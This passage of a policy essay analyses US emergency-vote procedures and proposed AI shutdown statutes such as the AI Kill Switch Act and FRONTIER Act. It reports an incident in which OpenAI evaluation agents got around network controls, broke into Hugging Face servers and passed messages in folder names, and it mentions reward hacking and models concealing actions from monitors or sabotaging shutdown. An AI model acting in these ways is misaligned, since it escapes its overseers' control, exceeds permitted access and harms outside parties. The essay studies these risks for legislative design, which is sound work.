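Some statutes keep out amendments by fixing the exact text that members vote on, but the 1976 Act does not. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) illustrates the danger with an example from the similar war powers procedure. The House added a passage on combating anti-Semitism to a resolution on the war in Yemen. The Senate's parliamentarian reportedly judged the addition unrelated, so the resolution lost its fast-track status and the Senate had to pass its own measure instead.

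A committee deadline works only with forced discharge, which takes the measure away from a committee that misses the deadline. In the Senate this happens automatically. In the House a member has to move to discharge the committee, and a majority can vote to table the motion, which defeats it. Since 2019 the House has barred tabling for war powers resolutions, but not for resolutions on emergencies.

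Protected floor access brings the measure up even if leaders don't want to schedule it. Limited debate then guarantees a final vote. In the Senate, it also lowers the votes needed from 60 to a simple majority, because supporters no longer need cloture.

The last part joins the two chambers' measures. Each chamber may pass its own resolution, but the President can sign only a text that both have passed. The Trade Act of 1974 solves this by requiring a chamber that has received the other's identical bill to take its final vote on that bill, but the National Emergencies Act has no such rule.

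### The Act's timetable

The table gives the latest day each step can happen under the Act if the second chamber refers a resolution to a committee on the day it arrives. Day 0 is the day the resolution goes to its first committee.

| Step | Limit | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| First committee reports | 15 calendar days | 15 |
| First chamber votes | 3 more days | 18 |
| Second committee reports | 15 more days | 33 |
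| Second chamber votes | 3 more days | 36 |
| If the texts differ, negotiators from both chambers report | 6 more days | 42 |
| Both chambers vote on the agreed text | 6 more days | 48 |
| President signs or vetoes | 10 days, not counting Sundays | 59 or 60 |

The Act sets no minimum time for any step. If everyone cooperates, both chambers can pass a resolution and the President can sign it on the day a member introduces it, but Congress could do the same under its ordinary rules. The deadlines matter when committees and leaders resist. The process can then take 47 or 48 days if the chambers pass matching texts, and 59 or 60 if they don't. It could take even longer, because the Act requires only that the chambers appoint negotiators "promptly", and a disputed motion to do so may need 60 votes in the Senate. The Act also sets no deadline for overriding a veto.

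The fastest resolution to pass both chambers so far took 17 days, in September 2019. One that took as long would have been of little use against the 18-day suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. A drafter could borrow the structure of the Act's timetable for an AI emergency, but would have to set most of the deadlines in hours rather than days.

The Senate has also added its own limits. It appears to allow one fast-track vote on each emergency in every six-month period, counted from the declaration. In 2023 this kept a House-passed resolution in a Senate committee for nearly two months. The Act requires a resolution to become the Senate's pending business once it leaves committee, but this one did not because senators were in the middle of another bill. In an emergency that unfolds over days, a limit of one vote every six months would prevent members from reconsidering when new evidence arrived.

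### A review that became optional

Congress meant to review every emergency regularly. The Act provides that within six months of a declaration, and every six months after that, each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves" to deal with emergencies.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee met twice in 1980 to consider whether to end the emergency Jimmy Carter had declared over Iran, and both times wrote to tell him it saw no need to. Its chairman, Frank Church, had helped lead the committee whose draft shaped the Act. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such meeting until 2005.

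The National Emergencies Act requires members of Congress only to "consider" a vote every six months, and the emergency continues if they do not, so the duty is easy to neglect. Both chambers now treat the review as an opportunity to vote if a member introduces a resolution.

The Act has a default expiry, but the President controls whether it takes effect. An emergency ends on its anniversary unless he publishes a notice in the preceding 90 days that it will continue, according to the House of Representatives' *Statutory Legislative Procedures*. Presidents have kept some emergencies going for decades this way. In July 2023 the House voted on resolutions to end five emergencies, the oldest declared in 2003, and no resolution got more than 30 votes.

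Senator Charles Mathias, who had offered the original fast-track procedure in 1974, sponsored the Act's 1985 change from a concurrent to a joint resolution. He thought a matter this serious called for the full lawmaking process. He also argued that the change made no practical difference, because a President who disagreed with both chambers would produce the same impasse under either kind of resolution.

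That was fair after *Chadha*, but it understated what Congress had lost since 1976. Under the original Act, the votes in February and March 2019 would have ended the emergency at the Mexican border without the President's agreement.

### What the votes achieved

| Emergency | Votes to end it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican border, early 2019 | House 245–182, Senate 59–41 | Vetoed; House override failed, 248–181 |
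| Mexican border, autumn 2019 | Senate 54–41, House 236–174 | Vetoed; Senate override failed, 53–36 |
| COVID-19, March 2022 | Senate 48–47 | No House vote |
| COVID-19, November 2022 | Senate 62–36 | No House vote |
| COVID-19, 2023 | House 229–197, Senate 68–23 | Signed on 10 April 2023 |
| Canada tariffs, April 2025 | Senate 51–48 | House rules blocked a vote |
| Brazil tariffs, October 2025 | Senate 52–48 | House rules blocked a vote |
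| Canada tariffs, October 2025 | Senate 50–46 | House rules blocked a vote |
| Global tariffs, October 2025 | Senate 51–47 | House rules blocked a vote |
| Canada tariffs, February 2026 | House 219–211 | Sent to a Senate committee |

The Senate passed nine of these ten resolutions, but only two of those nine got 60 votes. Without limited debate, opponents could probably have stopped the other seven, including the border resolution, which passed with 59. The lower threshold is therefore the most valuable thing the Act gives its users, ahead of speed.

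In 2019 the process was quick. Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, introduced the first resolution to end the border emergency on 22 February, a week after Trump declared it. The House passed the resolution four days later and the Senate passed it on 14 March. Trump vetoed it the next day, and on 26 March the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress tried again in September, after the next six-month period began, but the Senate fell seven votes short of an override.

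Only one resolution under the Act has become law, according to Roll Call's *House majority rules* (2025), and it ended the COVID-19 emergency. It took 91 days from introduction to signature. Joe Biden signed it despite strongly opposing it. His administration already planned to end the three-year emergency on 11 May, so the law shortened it by about a month.

In one case, the prospect of a forced vote may have been more effective than the votes that took place. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, George W. Bush suspended pay rules for federal construction contractors in the disaster area. On 20 October Representative George Miller, a California Democrat, introduced a resolution to end the emergency behind the suspension. Bush revoked his proclamation on 3 November, a day before the committee's deadline. Members of his own party had also been pressing him, so the approaching vote was probably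 only part of the reason. Still, a President who expects to lose a vote, or expects it to embarrass his allies, has a reason to give way first.

### The 342 days of H.J.Res. 72

On 1 February 2025 Trump declared emergencies that he used to put tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. He gave illegal drugs, chiefly fentanyl, as the main reason for the tariffs on Canada. On 6 March Gregory Meeks introduced H.J.Res. 72, a one-sentence resolution to end the Canadian emergency. The Foreign Affairs Committee had until 21 March to report it, and after that Meeks could move to discharge the committee.

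Five days after he introduced his resolution, the House adopted *H. Res. 211* (2025), a special rule, which is a resolution from the Rules Committee that sets the terms for debating other measures. It covered a bill to keep the government open, but its final section provided that each remaining day of that year's session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for resolutions ending the emergencies of 1 February. Those days therefore no longer counted toward the deadline for the committee considering his resolution. Members who wanted them to count had to vote down the terms of debate for the funding bill.

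In April, Tim Kennedy, a New York Democrat, proposed a resolution for the House to resume counting the days. The House sent it to the Rules Committee, which had written the suspension. On 2 April the Senate passed its own resolution on Canada, but the March rule also prevented a House vote on it, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Senate votes to block Trump administration’s tariffs on Canada (S.J. Res. 37)* (2025) pointed out. A week later the House voted 216 to 215 to stop counting days for Trump's global tariffs as well.

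Leaders had not yet suspended the procedure for a newer emergency, which Trump had declared on 30 July and used for tariffs on Brazil. Once its 15 days had passed, Meeks moved to discharge the committee on 15 September. The House tabled his motion by 200 votes to 198, according to The Lobby News' *H.J.Res. 117* (2025). The next day the House suspended the Act's procedure for that emergency and extended the earlier suspensions to 31 March 2026. To win enough Republican votes, leaders promised an earlier end date, and on 17 September they introduced a second rule moving it to 31 January, as the Congressional Record shows.

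In October the Senate passed three more resolutions to end tariff emergencies, including a second one on Canada. The House held the Canada resolution at the Speaker's desk without sending it to a committee.

By February 2026 the suspension had ended, and leaders wanted another one until 31 July, but this time they lost by 214 votes to 217. Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026) reports that three Republicans, Thomas Massie, Don Bacon and Kevin Kiley, voted with every Democrat. Kiley objected that a rule is meant to bring a bill to the floor and not "to smuggle in unrelated provisions".

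The House passed H.J.Res. 72 by 219 to 211 the next day, 11 February. Meeks had introduced it 342 days earlier, but the House had counted only fifteen of those days, four before the suspension and eleven after it. Meeks did not need a motion to discharge, because after the rule failed, the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, got unanimous consent for an hour's debate and a vote without amendments.

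Six Republicans voted for the resolution. Three of them (Dan Newhouse, Brian Fitzpatrick and Jeff Hurd) had voted the previous day for the rule that would have prevented the vote. Evidently, some members will support party leaders on procedure but oppose them on substance, which is why leaders prefer to fight over timing.

The expected veto probably reduced the majority for the resolution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs* argues that many Republicans who privately disliked the tariffs voted no because Trump was certain to veto the resolution, so a yes vote would have angered him without ending the tariffs.

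The debate exposed another weakness in the Act. According to the Congressional Record (2026), Mast argued that the resolution was not about tariffs, because it would end an emergency over fentanyl. Meeks answered that Canada supplied less than one percent of the drug and that the tariffs were raising prices. Both were partly right, but the Act allows a vote only on the whole emergency, so a member who thought fentanyl was an emergency but opposed the tariffs could not vote for that position. An AI statute would have the same weakness unless its fixed text allowed separate votes on the finding and on the order.

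### What happened in the Senate

The Senate received H.J.Res. 72 on 12 February and referred it to its Finance Committee. That was still the last recorded action in August, according to LegiList (2026). A new six-month period had begun on 1 February, so by the Senate's usual practice the resolution should have left the committee on about 27 February. The official list of actions gives no reason for the delay. The most likely explanation is that the Supreme Court ruled later in February that the law Trump had relied on does not authorize tariffs, which left senators with little to vote against. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in January 2027, the resolution will lapse.

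The ruling did not settle the dispute over tariffs on Canada. *Why the Senate won't vote to repeal new Canada tariffs* (Everett, 2026) reported in September that Trump had imposed new ones under a law almost a century old, which gives individual senators no way to force a vote. The law he used in 2025 let a single senator force one, and that April four Republicans joined the Democrats to pass a resolution ending the Canadian emergency. A fast-track procedure in an AI statute should therefore apply to any order that restricts a model because of the danger it poses, including orders under older laws such as export controls.

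### Why each chamber can stop its own clock

The Constitution lets each chamber "determine the Rules of its Proceedings". A procedure in a statute works as a rule of each chamber, so the House can change it without the Senate's agreement or the President's signature. The National Emergencies Act expressly preserves the right of either chamber to change the procedure "at any time", as it could any other rule. A stricter clause would not help much, because a later House could ignore it and a court would almost certainly refuse to order a vote.

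Both parties have used this power. In 2018 House Republicans switched off the war powers procedure for Yemen. In June 2021 Democrats did the same to a resolution from Paul Gosar, an Arizona Republican, that would have ended the COVID-19 emergency. Gosar introduced an identical one two days later, so they adopted a broader rule that covered every resolution on that emergency. Because of that rule, the House did not have to consider the two resolutions the Senate passed in 2022. Jim McGovern, who chaired the Rules Committee when Democrats adopted the COVID-19 rules, accused Republicans in 2025 of "sneaking" the tariff provision into their rule. Even when Democrats brought up their own resolution to end the border emergency in 2019, they used the same rule to switch off the procedure for any later resolution on it.

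The leaders have a case, because a single member can use the Act to take up the House's time with a hopeless resolution, as the five defeats of 2023 suggest. A drafter could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum number of sponsors. Tom McClintock, a California Republican who is sceptical of tariffs, supported the suspension for a different reason. He thought the House should wait for the Supreme Court to rule. By the time the Court ruled, Trump's tariffs had been in force for about a year. In an AI emergency, leaders will nearly always be able to point to an unfinished investigation or lawsuit as a reason to wait.

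Avoiding the procedure is harder in the Senate. The Senate normally sets a date for these votes by unanimous consent, and a senator who dislikes the proposed date can object and insist on the Act's timetable, so leaders have to bargain. The October vote on Canada, for example, was held under an agreement made three weeks earlier. Senate leaders have no equivalent of the special rule, which a House majority can adopt after an hour of debate.

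### What a drafter can do about it

The National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* recommends that members who dislike the procedure amend the Act, or at least vote separately on suspending it. A statute could require a separate vote, which would make a suspension more embarrassing, but the House could waive that requirement too. Under the 1976 Act, a chamber already needs a recorded vote to miss the deadlines, and the House held recorded votes on its tariff rules.

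A penalty that ends the emergency powers at once if either chamber stops the clock would let one chamber cancel an official's power by changing its own rules. A court would probably see this as the one-chamber veto that *Chadha* forbids.

A seven-day limit built into the power itself avoids this problem. The House cannot extend the limit by declaring that certain days do not count, because only a new statute can change it. Stopping the procedural clock would deny the President the vote he needs to keep using the power, so his allies in the leadership would have no reason to do it.

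A Speaker who wanted an emergency to lapse could suspend the fast-track procedure and let the one-week deadline for confirmation pass without a vote. No statutory drafting can prevent this. Members could use a discharge petition to bring the measure to the House floor without the leaders' consent, but that takes 218 signatures and usually far more than a week. The remaining protection is political, since the Speaker would take the blame if the AI model then caused harm.

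One bill before the U.S. Congress would end a national emergency after 20 days on which the chambers meet, unless Congress had approved it. At the rate the House met in 2026, that would take about 72 calendar days. Similarly, a standing House rule stops the count of days for war powers resolutions while members are working in their districts. An AI statute should set its deadline in hours, which should run whether or not Congress is in session.

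A drafter can still close the gaps in the existing rules that opponents have used. With automatic discharge in both chambers, Meeks would not have needed the motion he lost by two votes in September 2025. A rule like the one in the Trade Act would have required the House, once it took up H.J.Res. 72, to vote on the measure the Senate had already passed, if the two texts matched. The resolution would then have gone straight to the President instead of to another committee. The House could suspend these rules too, but its leaders would need a majority each time, and in February 2026 they could not get one.

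## Authorizing emergency action in advance

A contested joint resolution takes about a week, and a majority of the House can suspend the rules that would force a vote. Authorizing action in advance avoids both problems because Congress votes before there is an emergency. An official can then issue an order within hours of finding that the facts meet the statute's trigger.

An early vote also lets members set the limits of the power before anyone knows which company an official will use it against. They can also require preparations, because an order to shut down a model is of little use if the developer can't do it quickly, and Congress can't create that ability in the middle of a crisis.

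If officials lack a suitable emergency power, they will probably use an existing law in ways it was not designed for. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, it had to "awkwardly use an export law", according to the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The main law on economic emergencies, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), covers only threats whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States, according to *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so it does not obviously cover a model that escapes from a laboratory in California.

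But members who vote in advance don't have the facts of a real emergency, and a veto may stop them from taking the power back. The wording of the statute therefore matters even more than it would if Congress were going to vote again.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002 giving new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary would exercise them through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency.

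The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. As written, the bill would not cover a laboratory that had trained a very powerful model but sold nothing.

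Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all or some of its users, and shut it down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version.

The trigger is a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.)

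- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment, by the system, of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

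The Secretary decides whether a covered incident "has occurred". He must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. He may then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a complete shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and records of its activity, notify users as far as it can, and confirm that it has obeyed. The department then checks that the company has complied.

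A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and the bill treats silence as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. After giving a company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the department can fine it up to $20 million a day for violating an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

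The Secretary must send Congress a report on the incident, covering his determination, the actions he ordered and the company involved. The bill sets no deadline for this report, requires no vote and gives the order no expiry date. A shutdown would last until the Secretary lifted it, a court set it aside or Congress passed a law to end it, probably over a veto. A temporary response to one incident could therefore last for years without anyone having to decide it was still necessary.

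### Testing the trigger on the July 2026 incident

The sponsors present their bill as an answer to the break-in at Hugging Face. But its text has a drafting stamp dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the drafters cannot have had that case in mind when they wrote the exclusion for testing. It is hard to determine whether the bill would have applied to the break-in.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the agents were still being tested when they broke in. They were working on a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, so OpenAI could argue that everything they did was part of structured testing. An official could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

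The exclusion could produce odd results. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an agent that tried on 8 May to break into an internal software server to reach the internet. The agent was in a training run, which is not obviously a test, so its failed attempt might count as a covered incident while the successful break-in two months later did not.

The agents' goal matters too. OpenAI says they were trying to solve the evaluation, as it had told them to, and that only their methods were unintended. The bill's examples of lost control include altering safety restrictions without permission. The agents got around OpenAI's network controls, which is not quite the same as altering them. Concealment would be harder to prove. The agents passed messages to one another in folder names, but perhaps only because that was convenient. A drafter could avoid the argument about goals by covering unauthorized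 methods as well.

Coverage also depends on how the bill treats the unreleased prototype that was mainly responsible. The prototype probably passed the computing threshold, since OpenAI compared its scale to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. But the bill covers a company only if it offers "such technology" to others and earns enough from it. The bill plainly covers OpenAI if "such technology" means systems of that size in general, but not if it means the particular model, because OpenAI had no sales or revenue from the prototype.

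Finally, an official would have needed to know about the incident. The bill gives a company 15 days to report after it "becomes aware" of a covered incident, and OpenAI had several warnings.

| If OpenAI became aware on | What its staff knew | Report due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents had used forbidden internet access | 10 June | The break-in was a month away |
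| 27 June | An evaluation was behind suspicious network scanning | 12 July | The break-in had begun the day before |
| 5 July | Someone had taken administrator control of an internal server | 20 July | OpenAI was linking its agents to the break-in |
| 20 July | Its agents were probably responsible for the break-in | 4 August | The public had known for two weeks |

OpenAI would have a good argument for the last date. On 27 June its on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, and the company could say that the earlier events were not covered incidents. Even without that dispute, 15 days is too long for an emergency that may last only hours. A better rule would require a short notice within hours and the details later.

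The exclusion for testing is useful because companies should be able to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without risking a shutdown. It would work better if it depended on where the effects occurred. The exclusion could cover anything that stays inside the test environment, and end once a model enters a system whose owner has not agreed to take part.

### The FRONTIER Act also has emergency powers

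The main competing bill is Obernolte and Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. An "imminent catastrophic risk" triggers these powers, so the Secretary could act before anything had gone wrong.

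The risk must be a foreseeable one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill treats any loss of control as reportable, with no minimum harm, but allows emergency orders only for large events. In July, OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape, but to stop the agents, Commerce would have had to argue that they could foreseeably do far more damage than they had done at Hugging Face.

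The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. He can skip the usual notice if the danger is too imminent to allow it. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and he can renew it any number of times by making a new finding. Congress receives a copy of each order within three days but does not vote on it. The executive therefore decides whether its own power continues, as it does with annual renewals under the National Emergencies Act.

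The bill also delays most court review. A company can ask the Commerce Department for a hearing, which may take 30 days. But unless the company makes a constitutional claim, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If he let the provisional order lapse instead, he could repeat the 18-day suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 without a vote or ordinary court review.

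The drafting is otherwise careful. An order applies to modified versions of a model and to later models trained on its outputs, so a company can't avoid it by changing the version number. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against substantially similar activity unless the facts are materially different. Section 8 would also be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit the use of older powers such as export controls, though an official might get around this limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign users.

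### Emergency orders for the electricity grid

Congress has already authorized emergency orders to private companies in another technical industry, electricity. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, added in 2015, covers cyberattacks, physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms that threaten the grid. Once the President identifies a grid security emergency in writing, the Secretary of Energy may order emergency measures, without notice or a hearing if necessary. The definition of an emergency includes the "imminent danger" of an attack, so the President can act before any power is lost.

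Each order expires after at most 15 days. The Secretary can reissue it for up to 15 more, but only if the President states in writing that the emergency continues or that the measures are still necessary. The President must promptly notify the relevant committees of Congress. Utilities can recover substantial compliance costs through regulated electricity rates, but AI developers have no such rates, so Congress would have to provide the money some other way.

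| Design | Who decides | Must an incident have happened? | How long an order lasts | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Yes | No limit | Receives a report, with no deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | No | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Receives a copy within 3 days |
| Section 215A | President, then Secretary of Energy | No | 15 days, renewable | Receives prompt notice |

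The grid law is the best of the three models for limiting how long an order lasts, but its limit is weaker than it looks because the executive can renew an order without asking anyone. Section 202(c), an older part of the same Act, shows how this can go wrong. In May 2025, about a week before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to stay open for 90 days. The department renewed the order in August and again in November.

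### Anthropic's draft and the need for a judge

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could not shut down a model on its own authority. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. No other agency could suspend a model. The thresholds are the same 50 people and $1 billion, and the danger must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

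The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

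Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company published a framework asking Congress to let the government block or delay dangerous deployments. In the same week, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline. The Pentagon also blacklisted the company until a court struck that down, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). Hashim thinks the draft is the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious executive branch.

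A federal judge can sometimes issue a temporary order within a day, so going to court could be much faster than going to Congress. But the government would have to prove a technical case before acting, and the company holds most of the evidence. A full ruling might take weeks if the judge had to decide every disputed question afresh, with experts on both sides. Letting the official act first, but requiring proof within a few days, would keep most of the protection without the initial delay.

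Anthropic may still revise or add to the draft. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translates earlier proposals into legislative language and leaves out some newer ideas, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Hashim is critical of the draft but thinks it deals better than the FRONTIER Act with containment failures and with AI that automates AI research.

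### Writing a trigger for unknown technology

Any definition of a dangerous model will become outdated. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Commerce may raise that figure but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, some dangerous models will fall below the threshold. The Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold has a similar problem because the same sum buys more computing as prices fall, though the Secretary can revise the definition each year.

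Definitions of dangerous behaviour can be too broad. The Kill Switch Act's definition of lost control requires only that a system pursue an unintended goal. OpenAI's technical report describes reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw to get a good score instead of doing the task, as a common problem in training and evaluations. A coding assistant that did this for a paying customer would arguably meet the Act's definition. An official who read the definition literally might find a covered incident almost any week.

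A narrower list can leave out the next danger. Semafor reported that Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were preparing a separate bill in September, which Cruz said concerned catastrophic risks involving "biological or nuclear threats". An emergency power limited to those risks would not cover agents that escaped and broke into another company.

These problems are less serious if more drastic orders require more serious triggers. A statute could let an official slow a model down for 48 hours after any loss of control, but require evidence of likely deaths or very large losses before a shutdown. The Kill Switch Act's rule of proportionality has the same aim, but it leaves the official to judge what is proportionate. Congress could also require the official to find that the order is necessary. A federal law on natural gas emergencies requires the President to find both that a severe shortage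 "exists or is imminent" and that using the power is reasonably necessary, according to Columbia Law School.

The statute could also base the trigger on tests. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes that developers announce in advance which dangerous capabilities they will test for, what results would call for a stronger response, and what security measures would follow. They would then repeat the tests at set intervals. This would suit an emergency that builds up over months, with no single event marking its start. Companies might choose easy tests for themselves, so a regulator should set or approve the tests. The statute would still need a general trigger for loss of control, because tests can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

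### Misuse, and failure to use the power

With a broad trigger, an administration that wanted to punish a company could find a minor loss of control in almost any widely used model and threaten a shutdown, with fines of $20 million a day for disobedience. The threat alone might be enough. The recent use of emergency powers in energy policy is a warning. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) concludes that the Trump administration's orders overriding the planned retirement of power plants rest on shaky legal ground and differ significantly from past practice.

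Refusing to pass a statute does not keep companies safe, as Anthropic found in June. A statute that required written reasons, limited how long orders last and barred the use of older powers would give officials less room for abuse than they have now. The Kill Switch Act falls short of this because it adds a new power with no time limit and leaves the older ones in place.

A sudden shutdown would hurt businesses that depend on a model even if the official who ordered it acted in good faith. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a shutdown could interrupt their work unless they had a second model ready. A statute could reduce the damage, but not eliminate it, by directing officials to prefer partial restrictions or a return to an earlier version of the model.

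Pre-authorization allows an official to act but does not require it, and a President who considers the danger a hoax is unlikely to want a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act makes a small attempt to deal with this. Licensed evaluators who find an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026), but he only has to consider it. Congress could require him to answer in writing within a day and send a copy to both chambers. That would not force him to act, but members would learn early that someone with access to the model thought he should.

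### The tariff ruling and narrow readings

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on the emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, holding by six votes to three that a President's power under IEEPA to "regulate" imports does not include imposing tariffs. The Court did not decide whether drug trafficking or trade deficits were real emergencies, and it did not hold that Congress had delegated too much.

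The majority relied on the wording, observing that "regulate" does not usually include taxing, that Congress grants the two powers separately when it means to grant both, and that the other verbs in the list have nothing to do with raising revenue. Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for executive action of extraordinary importance, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The Congressional Research Service notes that the parts without a majority are not binding precedent.

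The practical lesson of the case is therefore that a statute should name each power it grants. The case does not require courts to interpret every emergency statute narrowly. The Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary order proportionate action, which "may include" stopping, suspending and shutting down a model. If the Secretary ordered a company to delete a model or stop training its successor, a judge could point out that every action on the list concerns running a model or giving people access to it. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this dispute by expressly mentioning development and internal use. Neither bill mentions deletion, so Congress would have to add it if it wanted to allow it.

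The ruling also strengthens the case for a new statute. Using an export law to take an American company's model away from Americans looks rather like finding an unexpected power in an old law, which courts are wary of under the major questions doctrine. Commerce could reply that its June order formally restricted only foreign nationals.

Companies should not expect a narrow reading to take effect quickly. The lower courts paused their own rulings against the tariffs while the government appealed, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled.

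### How much power Congress may hand over

The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, so a statute that authorizes the President to act in an emergency has to give him an "intelligible principle" to follow, in the words of a 1928 decision. In practice this standard has been easy to meet. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935. One statute let the President ban shipments of oil produced above state quotas but did not specify when he should. In 2025 the Court rejected a similar challenge to a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service.

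Unlike the 1935 oil law, both AI bills define the danger and require the official to find that it exists. Since the early nineteenth century, courts have allowed Congress to make powers depend on such findings. Some current justices would like a stricter test, which is another reason for a precise trigger and a short time limit.

The closest precedent is probably *Touby v. United States* (1991). Congress had let the Attorney General ban a new drug temporarily, without the usual lengthy procedure, if this was necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Court upheld the law unanimously. The statute barred courts from reviewing the temporary ban directly, but the Court accepted this because a person facing prosecution could still challenge the ban as a defence.

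A company may not have that defence under the FRONTIER Act. If the Secretary issued only a provisional order and the government sought fines for disobeying it, the company could apparently raise only constitutional objections, and could not argue that the Secretary had misjudged the danger. Congress could fix this by letting a company challenge any order in court from the first day. The order would stay in force during the challenge, so the shutdown would not be delayed.

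## Acting first and asking for a vote afterwards

No federal statute clearly authorizes an official to shut down an AI model in an emergency. An official who thought a model was about to cause a disaster might order a shutdown anyway and ask Congress to approve it later. Courts call that approval ratification, and it can make an unauthorized action lawful from the moment the official took it.

If Congress had already authorized short shutdowns, the first week of a shutdown would be lawful however members later voted. They would be voting only on whether to continue it.

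The difference matters most when Congress votes no. If Congress refuses to ratify an unauthorized shutdown, the shutdown was illegal from the start, and the company may be able to claim its losses. A lawful shutdown ends if Congress refuses to extend it, and the company normally gets no compensation for the days it was shut down.

### Lincoln's measures of 1861

Fort Sumter fell to Confederate forces on 13 April 1861, while Congress was out of session. Abraham Lincoln called members back for 4 July. Before they met, he mobilized 75,000 militia, blockaded the southern ports, recruited volunteers for three-year terms and enlarged the regular Army and Navy. He also let his commanding general suspend the writ of habeas corpus, so soldiers could hold people without bringing them before a judge.

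In his *July 4th Message to Congress*, Lincoln said he believed the militia call and the blockade were "strictly legal". He was less sure about the extra troops, which he said he had raised "whether strictly legal or not", trusting Congress to ratify the decision. He believed he had done nothing Congress could not have authorized. He also argued that the Constitution let him suspend habeas corpus, although Chief Justice Roger Taney had ruled in May that only Congress could do so.

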